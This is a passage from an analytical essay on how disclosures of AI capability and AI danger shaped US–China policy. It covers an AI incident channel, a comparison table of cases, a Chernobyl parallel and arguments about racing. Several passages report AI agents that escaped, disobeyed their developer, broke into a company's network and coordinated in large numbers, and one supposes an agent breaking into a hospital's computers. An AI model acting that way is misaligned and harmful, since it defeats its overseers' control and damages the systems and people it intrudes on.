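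The incident channel is harder to explain this way, because the Geneva meeting had not produced one. By 2026 the American president and the state of the trade dispute had changed, among other things, but the accidents were the change most obviously relevant to a system for reporting accidents. The disclosures probably influenced the governments' agenda more than their decision to meet. This is an inference from timing and subject matter, and a record of the preparatory talks could easily overturn it.

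Even with a working channel, an accident can look like an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe American assurances that it was unintended. To convince them, the Americans might have to explain what the model could do, how it had escaped and which flaws it had used. This information could help China build a similar weapon or repair a network that American spies were using. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He also thinks that both countries must first require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about.

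### Revealing power and revealing danger

These cases suggest that a government's reaction may depend on what is revealed. If it sees that a rival has a useful new model, it may want one of its own, but if it sees a rival's model escape, it may realise that its own models could escape too. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, since the harm might spread to other countries. The table compares the cases.

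| What became known | Mainly power or danger | What governments did | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's victories | Power | China issued a plan to lead in AI by 2030 | Probably, in a less ambitious form |
| DeepSeek R1 | Power | US agencies and allies restricted the app, and the US tightened chip exports and then loosened them | Partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Both | Britain tested it; no traceable Chinese decision | Probably |
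| Chinese supercomputers | Power | The US imposed sanctions and China stopped submitting machines | The sanctions partly, the withdrawal less likely |
| Chinese military purchases | Power, and dependence on American chips | China reportedly limited foreign access to databases | Partly |
| Escaped agents | Danger, but also power | The US and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | The dialogue probably, the channel less likely |

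The cases fit the idea loosely. Governments responded to revelations of AI's power with plans, restrictions or secrecy, and new cooperation came only after revelations of its dangers. However, the evidence for cooperation comes from a single set of events, and cooperating then required little of either country, because neither had to give up a chip or delay a model.

The response to the Chernobyl accident supports the idea that danger can quickly produce cooperation between rivals that demands little of them. After the nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation, which forced it to admit the accident. Five months later, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a convention that obliges governments to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, but does not oblige them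 to close reactors or dismantle weapons. The agreement resembles the AI incident channel.

Rivals sometimes responded to a display of power by imitating it, but this wasn't the most common reaction. China tried to catch up after AlphaGo, and OpenAI copied DeepSeek's openness, but the United States responded to Chinese supercomputers by cutting off their supplies. A rival that believes it is ahead has no need to copy, so it may prefer to hold the other side back. This may be why American and Chinese reactions look so different. For most of the period, the United States had better chips and could hurt China by refusing to sell them, whereas China had no similar way to slow Google down.

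Revealing that a technology is dangerous usually also reveals that it is powerful. The agents at Hugging Face disobeyed their developer, but they also got into a real company's network and coordinated in large numbers. A defence ministry might conclude that it should control such agents carefully, or that it should acquire its own. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos raises the same problem, because it described a valuable skill and warned about it.

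The dangers of AI can also be used to argue for developing it faster. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States race to stay ahead, partly because AI might escape human control. According to Rendall and colleagues, he reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country in a close race could not. They reply that the plan requires China to hold back while the United States pulls ahead. It also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

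Chinese officials have their own reason to distrust American warnings. When the head of a leading American company says everyone should slow down, he is asking China to accept being behind. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. An accident at an American company is more convincing than an essay by its chief executive, because the company didn't want the accident to happen. The evidence would be even more persuasive if a Chinese model had escaped too, since each government would then know its own developers could fail in the same way.

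According to Rendall and colleagues, the belief in a race to superintelligence is mostly American, and China does not yet appear to be racing. They warn that China may feel forced to start if the belief spreads. If they are right, revealing American AI capabilities could do more harm than revealing China's, because it might persuade China that it has to race. However, they can judge only by what China says and does in public, which may leave out a good deal, as with its missing supercomputers.

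They also propose that governments share ways of making AI safer, which would be less risky to reveal. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that stop people from using nuclear weapons without permission. A Soviet bomb with a lock was no more dangerous to Americans, and a rogue officer was less likely to set it off. A method for keeping AI agents inside a test might be worth sharing for the same reason, unless it also made the rival's agents reliable enough to use as weapons.
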